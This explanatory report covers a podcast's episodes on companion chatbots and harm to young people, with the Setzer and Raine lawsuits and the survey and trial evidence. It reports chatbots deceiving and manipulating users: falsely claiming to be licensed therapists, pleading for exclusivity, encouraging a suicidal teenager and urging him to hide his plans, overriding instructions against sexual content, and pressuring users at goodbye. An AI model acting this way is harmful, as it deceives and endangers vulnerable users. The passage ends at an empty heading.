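# The podcast Your Undivided Attention on AI companions and harms to young people

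## What do the episodes cover, and what happened in the Sewell Setzer case?

*Your Undivided Attention* is a podcast about how new technologies affect people and institutions. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US non-profit that campaigns on the design of social media and AI, produces it and releases an episode about every two weeks. The hosts are Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts as a user moves down a page. A 2024 listing also lists Daniel Barcay as a co-host, but by late November 2026 CHT's podcast page listed only Harris and Raskin.

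Since October 2024 the podcast has repeatedly covered companion chatbots, which people build or use for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than for tasks. This coverage began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. CHT advised her lawyers, which affects how far listeners can rely on the episodes.

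### The episodes

The first two episodes, the Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024) and *What Can We Do About Abusive Chatbots?* (2024), covered only the Setzer case. In 2025 the show brought in academics, according to the Center's episode list, and then returned to court cases with *AI is the Next Free Speech Battleground* (2025) and *How OpenAI's ChatGPT Guided a Teen to His Death* (2025). The 2026 episodes, listed in one podcast directory and the show's feed, covered psychological theory and then measurement.

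| Date | Episode | Guests | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Oct 2024 | When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot | Laurie Segall, journalist, with her interview of Megan Garcia | Generative AI exploits the need for intimacy, and Sewell's death may be an early sign of more to come |
| 7 Nov 2024 | What Can We Do About Abusive Chatbots? | Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia; Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director | The lawsuit could force Character.AI, and perhaps the industry, to change |
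| 2025 | Echo Chambers of One | Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn, MIT | Companion chatbots feel human but are platforms that maximize engagement |
| 2025 | People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI. | Sherry Turkle, MIT; Justin McLeod of the dating app Hinge | AI has a growing role in love and therapy, and needs rules |
| 31 July 2025 | AI is the Next Free Speech Battleground | Larry Lessig, Harvard Law School; Jain | Without regulation, judges will largely decide the limits on AI |
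| 26 Aug 2025 | How OpenAI's ChatGPT Guided a Teen to His Death | Carlton | A general-purpose chatbot did the same harm as a companion app, from the same incentive |
| 21 Jan 2026 | Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis | Zak Stein, who collects and analyzes such cases | An "attachment economy" exploits the human need to bond, and some users lose touch with reality |
| 27 Aug 2026 | We Measure What AI Can Do. We Should Measure What It Does to Us. | Imran Khan of CHT; Jared Moore, computer scientist | Tests of AI should cover its effects on people as well as its abilities |
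| 22 Oct 2026 | A New Way to Measure AI Safety for Kids | Mathilde Collin, founder of KORA | A benchmark of how models treat children can help make them safer |

By late November 2026, the podcast had released nothing newer on companion chatbots. The two episodes after the one on KORA covered transhumanism and the AI competition between the US and China. No guest in the table represents Character.AI or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In its notes for the two episodes whose titles refer to a teenager's death, CHT refers US listeners to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which takes calls and texts at any hour.

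### How Character.AI worked

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character.AI, had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google. They left in 2021 after Google refused to release it, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2024, Google rehired both and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia's lawyers say the founders developed the underlying technology while still at Google. Google has said it had no part in developing Character.AI's products.

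The app offers character chatbots, which are companion chatbots that play a fictional, historical or celebrity persona. The company made some and users made others. To make one, a user supplies a name, a picture and a prompt, which is a set of general instructions in ordinary language. Every character runs on the same large language model, a program that the company trained to produce text, and the prompt only guides the model's responses.

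In Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), the transcript of the 7 November episode, Carlton argued that Character.AI was presenting users as developers to escape responsibility for characters that its own model powered. Harris called it "a fake kind of customization" and compared it to a social media company disowning what its users post. A user does decide who the character is, so "fake" is a slight overstatement. But the company's model writes the sentences that reach other users, so Carlton's description is accurate on that point.

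The company could read conversations on the app, but parents could not read their children's, and someone who published a character could not read other users' chats with it. Harris contrasted this with Instagram and TikTok, where friends may notice from a child's public posts that something is wrong. (The contrast is weaker for private messages on those services, which outsiders can't see either.) Garcia had warned her son about online predators and sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), but according to Jain she did not know that this kind of product existed. Jain also said that until shortly before the episode, both major app stores had listed the app as suitable for everyone or for ages 12 and up. The rating then rose to 17 and above.

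### What Garcia and her lawyers say happened

Garcia filed her lawsuit in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* dates it to 23 October, and Roth (2024) reported it in The Verge that day. CHT's pages on the case mistakenly say November. Garcia's claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google include wrongful death. Jain told most of the story on the podcast about two weeks later, speaking as an advocate and before any court had tested any of it.

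By her account, Sewell used Character.AI for about ten months, from around April 2023. The earliest conversations the lawyers have are harmless factual questions and banter. He then became absorbed in role-play as the twin brother and lover of a character that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Carlton said some of the conversations were highly sexualized. In one storyline the Daenerys character was assaulted, and Jain believes Sewell felt he had really failed to protect her.

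Months before his death, Setzer was writing that he was tired of his life and wanted to live in the character's world. Jain said the character told him to come as soon as he could and asked him to promise not to be attracted to any woman in his own world. Tech Justice Law Project, which Jain directs, likewise alleges that he received messages urging him to stay "loyal" by keeping away from "other women".

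When Sewell brought up suicide, the chatbot sometimes discouraged him, but at other times it asked about his plans or returned to the subject after he had left it. In the conversations they had access to, Jain's team found no pop-up directing him to help. They also found no sign that the company had alerted his parents or the police.

Sewell died in February 2024. Police found his last exchange with the Daenerys character on his phone and included it in their report. He told the character he missed it and asked what it would say if he could come home right away, and it urged him to. Jain said this exchange took place seconds before Sewell's death.

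Garcia and CHT state the cause of Setzer's death without qualification. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that her son's death was "the result of prolonged abuse by AI chatbots", and CHT's notes to the first episode describe the abuse as fact. Jain was more careful, saying that "there may have been other factors at play in his real life" and that she did not think anyone on her side disputed this. She claimed that the character drew him into a fantasy in which he had to go to its world.

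If the quotations are accurate, they show what the software produced for a 14-year-old who was writing about suicide, but they cannot show what he would have done without the app. The police report, a source outside the lawsuit, also records the final exchange. Jain's statement that no warning ever appeared covers only the chats her team had obtained.

Character.AI offered condolences and pointed to new safety features. It told another podcast, Machines Like Us, for the episode *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, that it had added a notice of time spent on the app and prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person, and that parental controls would follow. The company also said that it had no ongoing relationship with Google beyond a one-time license of its technology. In December 2024 it introduced safety measures for teenagers, as The Verge noted in *Character.ai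 responds to a wrongful death lawsuit aimed at its chatbots*. It then asked the court to dismiss the case, extending its "sincerest sympathies" to Garcia in the filing. None of these statements addresses the messages that Jain quoted, and the features came too late to affect what Sewell saw.

### The plaintiffs' product tests

In the same 7 November conversation, Jain and Carlton went beyond one boy's chats and described tests of the live app to show that other users could encounter the same behavior.

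In one set of tests, the team created characters and instructed them in the prompt not to kiss or be sexual. Jain said the model overrode this instruction "within minutes" over multiple rounds. Carlton added that characters departed from their makers' specifications more generally. If that is right, it weakens the claim that users control the characters they make.

The team also tried the "therapist" and "psychologist" characters, which Jain said the app's home page recommended as some of its most used. Within minutes, these characters insisted that they were real people with a license and a PhD. The screen displayed a notice that everything characters say is made up, but Jain said they were so convincing that the testers sometimes wondered whether a person had taken over. Carlton pointed to app-store reviews and Reddit posts by users who believed they were talking to a human.

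Jain described a third kind of test, in which a user repeatedly expressed an intention to die. No pop-up with a helpline number appeared, and in many cases the character returned to the subject after the user changed it. She said she had seen characters on the app that morning, before the recording, whose descriptions offered help with suicidal feelings but whose conversations encouraged suicide.

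These tests are useful as demonstrations. An app that produces a false claim to be a licensed therapist is faulty even if it does so in only one chat. But Jain gave no failure rate or count of characters or conversations on air, so the episode doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would have encountered these problems. The testers were also preparing or supporting a lawsuit.

When Harris asked what training data might explain the model's sexual content, Jain answered, "We don't know." Carlton said the data probably included illegal images of child abuse, because researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found such images in public datasets that many developers use. This is a guess based on common industry practice, and the episode offers no direct evidence about Character.AI's own data.

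### CHT's part in the lawsuits

Carlton was commenting on a case that her own organization, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), had worked on. CHT's *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI and Google describes the organization as "expert consultant" and "technology consultant" to Garcia's lawyers. CHT briefed and trained the legal team on how the technology works, researched the app's design and studied psychological risks in similar products. It also helped shape arguments about why the company designed the app as it did. The plaintiffs' announcement of the suit, from Tech Justice Law Project, credits CHT with "expert consultation".

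CHT had a similar role in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its case study of the OpenAI lawsuit, CHT describes itself as expert consultant and technical advisor to the family's lawyers "on the launch of the case" and says it "drove vital messaging" about the chatbot's design. Carlton wrote in Tech Policy Press that she had "served as a technical expert on both cases".

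CHT has disclosed its role in writing, but the podcast's notes for the October and November 2024 episodes leave it out. The November notes introduce Carlton only as CHT's policy director. They correct two of Jain's statements, on app-store age limits and on the law that shields online services, but do not mention that CHT was working with Jain.

A listener could have picked up hints of CHT's role. Carlton spoke of "our testing" and "our assertion", and Harris thanked CHT's policy team alongside the two legal organizations behind the suit. Harris may have disclosed the role in the spoken introduction, which the published transcript omits.

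In its notes to the Raine episode, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says that the podcast reflects its own views and that "nothing said is on behalf of the Raine family or the legal team". This disclaimer doesn't mention that CHT, Carlton's organization, was advising that legal team, but CHT's *Key Takeaways*, a companion article on the same case, does.

It seems fair to hear these three episodes as partly campaign material, though CHT does not describe them that way. The first Setzer episode came out a day after the reported filing date, and the Raine episode came out on the day the Raine family sued. Jain said on air that she saw the litigation as moving alongside "creating narrative about the case", and Harris closed that episode by asking listeners to spread word of it.

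This doesn't make the account false. Jain and Carlton worked on the case, so listeners learned more from them than they would have from two people who hadn't. But both were on the same side of the lawsuit, so Carlton's agreement with Jain isn't independent confirmation. Press coverage is not always an independent check either, since CHT lists the more than 150 media stories on the Garcia case under its own communications work.

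## How do the episodes say chatbots gain a hold on young users?

The podcast's explanation starts with pressure from investors. In the Center for Humane Technology episode of 7 November 2024, Harris imagined himself running Character.AI, which had raised $150 million and which investors valued at $1 billion. To justify that valuation quickly, he said, he would sign up as many people as possible, of any age, and keep them on the app as long as possible. He would use whatever worked, including flattery, sexualized conversation, false claims of expertise and a fantasy partner for everyone. The "race for engagement" familiar from social media would then become a "race to intimacy".

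On this account, growth depends on engagement optimization, designing or training a product to increase how often and how long people use it, and intimacy matters because it brings people back. Barcay made the same case in the Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One*, saying that companies once competed for attention and now compete for affection.

Time spent with a chatbot is less closely tied to revenue than time on social media, where every extra minute sells advertising. Harris noted that Character.AI had paying customers, and Jain said the app was expensive to run, so an extra hour of chat from a subscriber costs the company money and earns nothing directly. Maes gave a better explanation of how companies benefit from longer use. They also want conversations as data, and a chatbot that remembers its user is hard to leave for a competitor. For OpenAI, the Center for Humane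 Technology points to executives' talk of getting the "data flywheel" going, meaning that more use yields more data and so a better product. But Harris was reasoning from incentives, and no guest on the November episode produced an internal document showing that Character.AI thought this way.

### The features

Anthropomorphic design makes software seem human, for example by giving it claimed feelings or an invented daily life. Carlton described a character that apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been having dinner. She also described characters that claimed they could reach out and touch the user, and speech with fillers such as "um". Character.AI later added voice calls, in which a character based on a celebrity often had that celebrity's voice.

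Carlton was more struck by small pleas for exclusivity, such as "Please don't ever leave me" and "I hope you never fall in love with someone in your world". She said these lines build up over months, and a user could easily miss how the attachment formed. Harris compared them to the way cults cut members off from outsiders.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, even when what it says is false or harmful. Barcay thinks most people mistake it for simple compliments. He said the model infers what role the user wants it to play and plays it, as an improv actor would. Pataranutaporn said a user may doubt an idea at first but come to believe it after hearing it confirmed so often.

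The episodes describe two more features mainly through the case of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old ChatGPT user. Carlton (2025), in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*, argued that ChatGPT could have just answered his homework questions, but OpenAI had designed it to extend the conversation with follow-up questions. It also stored intimate details and used them in later chats. Maes granted that memory is convenient because users don't have to repeat themselves. Barcay worried that a company with the wrong incentives would hold the same knowledge that a con man works to obtain.

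### Chosen features and learned behavior

Carlton said that Character.AI "intentionally used" anthropomorphic design to keep Sewell Setzer online longer. Some features, such as voice calling and memory, have to be built deliberately, but other behavior can emerge from training without anyone asking for it. For example, a model trained on human conversation may make excuses about dinner because people do. The characters that turned sexual in Jain's tests did so despite a written instruction not to. Harris spoke of AI "autonomously discovering strategies", which is hard to reconcile with Carlton's claim of intent, and Barcay worried about models that learn to isolate people "unintentionally".

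Barcay also suggested how this could happen. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. If a developer also treats time spent as a sign of preference, the model will learn whatever prolongs a chat, including manipulation. The company would then have chosen the reward but not the behavior it produced. Barcay named no company that trains on time spent. Still, leaving such behavior in place after seeing it is a choice, and Carlton's claim is easier to defend if it refers to that choice.

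The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI meant its models to gain a hold on users. The company knew of the risk, since it wrote in a report based on data from before Adam's death that users might form social relationships with the model, "reducing their need for human interaction" (quoted in Tuquero, 2025, for PolitiFact). In August 2025 it also promised that its next model, GPT-5, would feel like "a helpful friend". But The Decoder reported that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o, the model Adam used, "insufficiently aligned", which suggests that it behaved in ways its makers had not wanted.

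Carlton's most specific evidence about Character.AI was a research paper, which she did not name. She said that both founders had co-written it while at Google and that it was about "the harms of anthropomorphic design". The most likely candidate is *LaMDA* (2022), by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, which describes a family of Google chatbot models. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, are both among its 60 authors and, according to a footnote, did the work while at Google.

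If this is the paper, Carlton was right about who wrote it but misleading about its subject. Most of it explains how to make a chatbot's answers better, safer and more factual. Its summary does not mention anthropomorphism, which comes up in a section on impersonation near the end. Harris took her to mean a paper specifically about these harms, and she did not correct him. The author list doesn't show who wrote that section, though it is reasonable to expect that both founders knew about it.

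Another passage in the paper may be more useful to CHT, because it shows that the founders' old team treated giving interesting answers and keeping users talking as separate goals. Thoppilan and colleagues wanted the model's answers to be interesting "distinctly from its ability to engage the user in further interaction".

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) also described this risk. It gave the example of a chatbot that answers an anxious user by claiming to be a "fully qualified" therapist, which is very close to what Jain's team later found on Character.AI. The paper appeared more than a year before Sewell opened the app, and it said the likelihood of such harm needed further analysis. The subject has since grown into a field of its own. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) sort 21 concerns into five categories.

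### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

The Center for Humane Technology episode on Adam Raine extends the argument beyond apps built for romance and role-play to ChatGPT, the world's most popular general-purpose chatbot. This wider scope makes the argument much more important. The facts that follow come largely from his parents' complaint and the chats they released.

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By December, he had allegedly told it about suicidal thoughts, according to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025). By March 2025, he was spending about four hours a day on it, and he died in April. The Center for Humane Technology reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times, and that OpenAI's automatic flags for self-harm rose tenfold in four months. Arshad reports 377 flagged messages.

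The comparison of mentions is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT writes much more than its users do. One of its replies to Adam was 384 words long. A message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also counts as a mention. The rise in flags is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's own system was detecting a worsening situation during the conversations.

The content of the chats matters more than either count. In March Adam wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. Tuquero quotes the reply, which suggested that his brother knew only what Adam chose to show him and ended, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The reply combines a claim of friendship, a plea for exclusivity and a reminder of how much he had confided. When he later wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice his plans and stop him, ChatGPT advised him against letting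 anyone notice and offered the chat as the place where he would be seen. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help with a note.

In its first response, on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations and said it was trying to fix this (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

OpenAI's formal answer in November 2025 was more combative. The company said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms, which forbid using the product for suicide or self-harm. In the filing, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, OpenAI blames his "misuse" of the chatbot at least in part. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also said ChatGPT had directed him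 to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI called the family's excerpts selective and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

Earlier risk factors would weaken the claim that a homework tool made a healthy boy suicidal, but they wouldn't rule out that it made a vulnerable boy worse. The terms of use don't explain why ChatGPT replied as it did. The more than 100 referrals could have appeared in the same chats as the messages the family quotes, and outsiders can't tell which were typical because the transcripts are sealed. The point about long conversations fits CHT's argument best, because a product that encourages people to keep talking exposes its heaviest users to its weakest safeguards, whether or not anyone intended that.

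### Echo chambers and artificial intimacy

Maes is also concerned about harms other than suicide. She said that social media sorted people into groups with shared views, whereas a sycophantic chatbot could produce "bubbles of one", in which a person drifts toward a view of the world that nobody else holds. Pataranutaporn added that people who let software smooth over their dealings with others may lose the ability to control their anger.

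Maes and Pataranutaporn disagreed about whether AI is neutral. Maes thought it could be, since the same technology can pull people away from others or help them with their friendships. Pataranutaporn replied that someone's intention always lies behind it. They still want similar things, including tests of whether a model leads people toward human company.

Maes also proposed that an AI should never refer to its own beliefs, intentions, goals or experiences, because it has none. Barcay took this to rule out even a remark like "That's a really interesting idea". Pataranutaporn was less strict. He said that people enjoy fictional characters in theater and games, and that the danger begins when they can no longer tell fiction from reality. His version suits character chatbots better, since it would allow role-play but not the "therapist" chatbot that claims to be a real person.

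Sherry Turkle takes the harder line. She and Justin McLeod, head of the dating app Hinge, spoke with Barcay at a conference for therapists in April 2025, and the podcast released an edited version of the conversation as Center for Humane Technology's *People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI* (2025). In Barcay's summary, Turkle repeatedly said that a chatbot has no inner life, however much it seems to. She had already written with Pataranutaporn, in *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, that a chatbot's emotion is only "a performance of emotion".

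By August 2026, Turkle was objecting to chatbots using the first person at all. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". She says people who name their cars are projecting, which answers the usual objection that people anthropomorphize everything. Her distinction seems sound because a car does nothing to encourage the idea that it is a person, but it doesn't show that people would stop growing attached to chatbots that didn't say "I".

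McLeod described useful things AI could do. Hinge uses it to coach people in writing their profiles and, increasingly, to help match them. Hinge's *Sessions Live Recap* (2025) quotes his principle of "utility over engagement", which means the app should succeed when its users go out on dates. This is the company's own favourable account of itself. A dating app also has an obvious point at which the user should leave, but such a point is harder to identify for a chatbot that offers friendship.

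### Stein on attachment

Zak Stein makes the most far-reaching claim of any guest, that companion chatbots exploit attachment, the bond infants form with their caregivers. He says this bond becomes the template for later relationships. Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready* sets out his view of this practice, which the podcast calls attachment hacking. He considers it worse than capturing attention because attachment shapes who a person becomes. He says it also requires a different kind of help, in which families treat the user as someone leaving a bad relationship, keep in touch, avoid ultimatums and expect grief.

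Stein distinguishes chatbots from the teddy bears that children have always loved. He says a bear never tries to convince a child that it is real, and that it helps the child learn to manage without a parent in the room. He adds that a healthy child prefers the parent to the bear. He fears that a chatbot takes over the soothing permanently. A therapist who commented on the article thought he had missed another difference: a child with a bear still has a family around it, while many chatbot users turned to the software because they had already lost that kind of support.

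Stein also has a theory about AI psychosis, a press term for delusions or loss of contact with reality that develop during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. He believes that people check their sense of reality against others using "mirror neurons", brain cells that he links to reading other minds. A chatbot has no mind to read, so he suspects that spending hours trying to read one can disturb this whole system, even in people with no history of psychosis. CHT calls this a hypothesis and supports it only with a remark that schizophrenia may involve mirror neurons. This is weak support, but Stein's argument about attachment doesn't depend on the theory.

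David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has called the alarm over AI psychosis a "moral panic". Stein replies that the famous cases are the most visible examples of a much more common problem. He thinks the term "AI psychosis" is misleading because it makes the problem sound rare and diagnosable. In his view, the greater harm is to people who would never qualify for a diagnosis but come to prefer closeness with machines to closeness with humans.

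This doesn't really answer Sacks, because harm that falls below the threshold for diagnosis is difficult to count. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026), Stein has analyzed "dozens" of cases by reading transcripts and interviewing the people affected. That is a good way to learn how such episodes unfold, but it can't establish how many users have them.

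The cases also provide less evidence about children than the argument needs. CHT's list of harms for the episode includes job loss, divorce and involuntary psychiatric commitment, which mostly affect adults. Its companion article mentions one teenager and a husband who left his family. Stein's warning about a generation unable to form healthy attachments is therefore an extrapolation from theories of child development.

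### The proposed changes and their costs

In its takeaways from the Raine case, the Center for Humane Technology says companies could turn off human-like behavior by default and limit daily use. It says they could also recognize users in crisis and respond properly instead of showing a generic warning. Carlton adds that companies could redirect users to human help.

The first change would make chatbots somewhat less warm and harder to use. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) counts ease of use among the benefits of human-like systems, because familiar behavior is easier to predict. Arshad reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users complained that the new model was cold and mourned relationships they had lost. A default is a mild measure because adults could switch the warmth back on, but teenagers could too unless the company checked ages. The change would alter almost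 everything about an app like Character.AI, where the human-like behavior is the product.

OpenAI's stated position is closer to this than it may seem. In an October 2025 post that Tuquero quotes, chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT should act like a friend "if you want" it to. The dispute is therefore partly about how ChatGPT should behave by default, and about whether a 16-year-old should be able to ask it to act like a friend.

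Daily limits would have affected Adam, who used the chatbot four hours a day. They would also stop a student studying for an exam, because a timer applies to homework and confiding alike. People who value a chatbot's company would lose some of it, and some would presumably move to another app. A limit could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, so it would need an exception or a handover to a person.

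Lizzie Irwin of CHT and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that works on children's online safety, want companies to stop chatbots from holding crisis conversations. CHT notes that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted material, so it could refuse these conversations too. Torney argues that giving a helpline number does little if the chat continues.

Refusing to discuss a suicidal thought can do more harm than refusing to provide a song lyric, because someone who confides the thought and is refused may not confide it again. Many people also use chatbots because they find them cheaper than counseling. For them, redirection to human help is better than refusal if someone answers. According to OpenAI's account in MLex, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

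## How well does research support the episodes' claims?

The podcast makes three claims that researchers can test separately: many young people use chatbots as companions, the products use manipulative tactics to keep them engaged, and this use harms them. Good survey evidence supports the first claim, although the figures depend heavily on what counts as a companion. Researchers have also documented manipulative replies, but they know much less about how often chatbots harm adolescents.

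### How many young people use chatbots as companions?

The best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which reports the results of a survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. About half used companions regularly. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that 719 of the teenagers came from a randomly sampled panel and the other 341 from a panel without random sampling.

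The survey defined AI companions broadly. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes the definition as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and notes that it included ChatGPT and Claude, which teenagers also use this way. Slides by Robb, who co-wrote the survey, show that respondents also read that the questions were not about homework helpers. Even so, Robb told Education Week (2025) that the result was high enough to make him wonder whether some teenagers had confused companions with tools like ChatGPT, though he still thought many were using companions.

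Only a third of teenagers in the same survey used companions for social or relational purposes, according to the title of eMarketer's chart. So fewer than half of those who had tried a companion used it for the kind of relationship that worries the podcast's guests.

Newer surveys cover younger children and other countries:

- For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), researchers questioned 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026.
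- Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children of the same ages, published in October.
- NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers that October survey and another by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, of 5,500 schoolchildren.
- Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes Gallup's online survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries.

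| Survey | Ages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | Nearly three quarters |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17 | Used one for social or relational purposes | One third |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17, AI users only | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Would go to a chatbot first about feelings | 5% |
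| Common Sense Media, October 2026 | 9–12 | Ever used a chatbot or companion | Nearly half |
| JED Foundation, 2026 | 9–17 | Used a chatbot for schoolwork and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two thirds |
| Gallup, 2026 | 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The two Common Sense Media surveys from 2026 show how unsteady such figures are. In March, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds said they had used an AI chatbot. The October figure for "an AI chatbot or companion" was lower, though the category sounds broader. Differences in wording and sampling are a more likely explanation than children giving up chatbots in the meantime.

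Most of the 37% of young AI users who had discussed their feelings with AI did so monthly or less. Only 13% of young AI users did so at least once a week, including 5% who did so daily. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

Companionship looks even less common when measured by messages rather than by people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. This is consistent with the surveys, because a teenager may ask a hundred homework questions and have one conversation about feeling alone.

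The podcast is right that companion use is common, if occasional use counts. Close attachment appears to be rarer. In Gallup's survey, about 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries those with AI companions most often rated the relationship as medium in quality. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

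### Do the products use manipulative tactics?

Jain and Carlton described characters that pleaded with users not to leave, but both were working on the lawsuit. Academic researchers have looked for similar behavior when users say goodbye.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard and colleagues tested several apps, including Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, by having OpenAI's GPT-4o play the human user. (He is not Daniel De Freitas, who co-founded Character.AI.) GPT-4o opened with a question or a casual comment, and the researchers then gave it each of the companion's replies with an instruction to carry on naturally.

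Two coders then independently sorted the responses into six types of manipulation. In one, the chatbot implies that it would be hurt emotionally if the user left. In another, it asks questions that press the user to answer. Two authors also read the replies to each goodbye and judged whether they were manipulative.

The test of goodbyes is stronger evidence than the plaintiffs' tests, because the team followed a set procedure across several apps and did not rely on one person's impression. Classifying the replies still takes some judgment, since a question like "Are you going already?" can be pressure or politeness. The chats were simulated, so they show what the apps produce but not how a lonely 14-year-old would respond. The test also can't capture the slow build-up over months that Carlton considered most important.

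Common Sense Media has also assessed companion apps and, according to Robb's slides, rated Character.AI, Replika and other popular platforms "Unacceptable" for users under 18. The rating combines what the testers saw with the organization's view of how much risk is tolerable, so it doesn't measure how often the apps give harmful replies.

Young users' reports point the same way but measure something different. Axios reports that 34% of teenagers who use companions had felt uncomfortable with something a bot said or did. In the March 2026 survey, 17% of child chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult. Questions like these can detect sexual or frightening content, but they will tend to miss flattery, because a child who enjoys it has no reason to report discomfort.

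### Does companion use harm young people?

Lonely children tend to use AI more. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The difference in happiness was modest. Daily users rated their lives 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. The survey counted search summaries and image generators as AI, so these figures are weak evidence about companions in particular.

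Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who oversees research at the foundation, told NPR that its data can't show whether AI use contributes to distress or whether distressed students turn to AI. Gallup and Common Sense Media give the same warning.

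Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest both that children with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it may make their difficulties worse. If this holds up, it would fit the podcast's account better than the idea that chatbots make healthy children ill.

Family circumstances could also explain part of the link. The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported on an international study that tied young people's wellbeing more closely to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*, 2026). A child who feels unsafe at home may well be lonelier and more likely to confide in an AI companion.

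#### What the experiments add

Random assignment deals with this problem because loneliness doesn't affect who is assigned to use the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). β is the estimated difference between the groups, and the p-value means a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if giving up AI made no difference. The two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socializing.

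The gap was larger two weeks after participants had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This is a little odd if AI use causes loneliness, since the benefit should have faded. Participants may have kept up the social habits they had formed, or the estimates may just be imprecise. Participants also knew they were giving something up, which could have affected their answers.

Of these users, 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity. Their written answers suggest that without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given it. This supports the worry that chatbots displace human contact, and a useful chatbot could make people lonelier in this way even if it didn't flatter them or pretend to be a friend. But the trial doesn't directly support Stein's theory about attachment.

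The podcast's MIT guests, Maes and Pataranutaporn, worked with OpenAI researchers on another experiment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. Their four main outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which they scored from 1 to 5. Measuring these together lets researchers see whether people who depend on a chatbot also grow lonelier.

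A randomized trial supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assign. If participants decide how long to chat, a link between longer use and loneliness has the same competing explanations as in a survey. Fang and colleagues point out that effects can vary considerably with personality and how much people already socialize. An average across the whole group could hide serious harm to a few people or relief for others.

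#### Possible benefits

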